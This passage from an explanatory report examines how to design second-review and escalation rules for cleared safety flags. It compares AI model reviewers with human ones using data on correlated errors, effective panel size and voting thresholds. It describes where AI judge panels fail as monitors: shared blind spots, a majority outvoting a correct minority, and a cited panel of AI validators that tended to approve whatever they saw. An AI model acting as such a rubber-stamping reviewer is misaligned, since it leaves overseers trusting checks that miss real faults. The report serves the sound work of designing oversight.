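| Pair of reviewers | Correlation of errors | Real flags both miss | First reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 4% | 80% |
| A leading model and an open-weight one | 0.07 | 5% | 74% |
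| Two fingerprint examiners | 0.11 | 6% | 71% |
| Two copies of Qwen | 0.36–0.39 | 10% | 49–51% |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 13% | 35% |

Adding more models achieves little. If *k* reviewers have an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families and found a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

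The models look somewhat worse on Kohli's task than they would on valves. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The task deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible readings. Even so, a unanimous panel was right only 91% of the time, so unanimity among AI reviewers is weaker evidence than it appears.

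The second reviewer should therefore be as different from the first as possible. Tieman and Markou suggest a way to choose one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). They measured how much shared structure a compression program could find in the outputs of 38 models. Pairs of models with less shared structure failed together less often, although the relationship was modest.

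A weaker model can be the better second reviewer. The leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study were wrong about 8% of the time, and the open-weight ones about 34%. If those were the rates at which they missed real flags, two leading models would both miss 4.8% of them, but a leading model and an open-weight one would both miss only 3.6%. But the weaker model would also dispute about a third of the sound clearances, which could mean more than 600 needless escalations in a set of 2,000 flags. A person is probably a better choice for the most dangerous flags, though none of these studies measured how much people's errors overlap with models'.

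### Where to spend second decisions

Re-adjudicating all 2,000 cleared flags at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours. A second decision is worth making if

*w* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *w* is the share of clearances that are wrong, *d* the chance that the second reviewer catches a wrong one, *L* the loss from a missed fault, and *c* the cost of deciding again. If one flag in 200 is real and first reviewers miss a fifth of those, about one clearance in 1,000 is wrong. An independent second reviewer catches 80% of these, so the second decision pays only when a missed fault would cost more than

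15 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = 18,750 minutes

or about 310 hours. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold doubles to 625 hours. The ordinary missed fault in the earlier examples cost 200 hours, which is too little to justify a second decision on every flag. A valve whose failure could kill someone is far above either threshold.

The organisation should therefore re-adjudicate every clearance in the severe group and a random sample of the rest. Re-adjudicating 200 severe clearances and 5% of the other 1,800 takes about 73 hours. The sample will seldom contain a wrong clearance, but it shows how often reviewers disagree. Someone other than the first reviewer has to decide which flags are severe, because reviewers could otherwise avoid a second decision by giving a flag a lower rating.

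An organisation can also choose which flags to re-adjudicate by difficulty, but it will miss many errors if it picks only the ones reviewers call hard. Examiners agreed much less on prints they rated difficult, but in Ulery and colleagues' study, difficulty did not predict whether an examiner would repeat a wrong exclusion. Reviewers may be quite confident about the flags they get wrong.

### One dissenter or a majority

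When reviewers disagree, the organisation can escalate the flag or let a majority decide. Suppose that reviewers make independent errors, each missing 20% of real flags and wrongly escalating 5% of harmless ones, and that 1,990 of 2,000 flags are harmless:

| Rule for clearing a flag | Real flags lost | Harmless flags sent upward |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer clears it | 20% | 100 |
| Two reviewers must both clear it | 4% | 194 |
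| Two of three reviewers clear it | 10.4% | 14 |
| Three reviewers must all clear it | 0.8% | 284 |

The majority rule loses more than twice as many real flags as the two-reviewer rule, even though it uses an extra reviewer, because it overrules a reviewer who is alone in noticing something. It also escalates very few harmless flags, so it is a reasonable choice when a needless escalation does about as much harm as a missed fault. The flag rule exists because a missed fault usually does much more harm.

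Experiments with AI panels show how often a majority can outvote a correct minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the best single model (90.5%). Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that no way of combining the votes can recover these correct answers without an answer key. But an escalation rule only has to detect that the models disagree. At least one model was right on about nine-tenths of the questions the majority got wrong, so a rule that escalated any disagreement would have sent those questions to a person, along with many that the majority got right.

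An organisation can choose a threshold between these extremes. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested a panel of AI validators that tended to approve whatever they saw. Majority voting caught only 19.2% of invalid outputs. When four votes were enough to reject an output, the panel caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. It still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid outputs because no voting rule can correct an error that nearly every reviewer makes.

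A single dissent should be enough to escalate a severe flag, and the next layer should receive both decisions, both reasons and the original log. The reviewers should not settle their disagreement first, because a junior reviewer who found the sticking valve might defer to a senior one. Examiners in the firearms study were especially reluctant to contradict a senior colleague.
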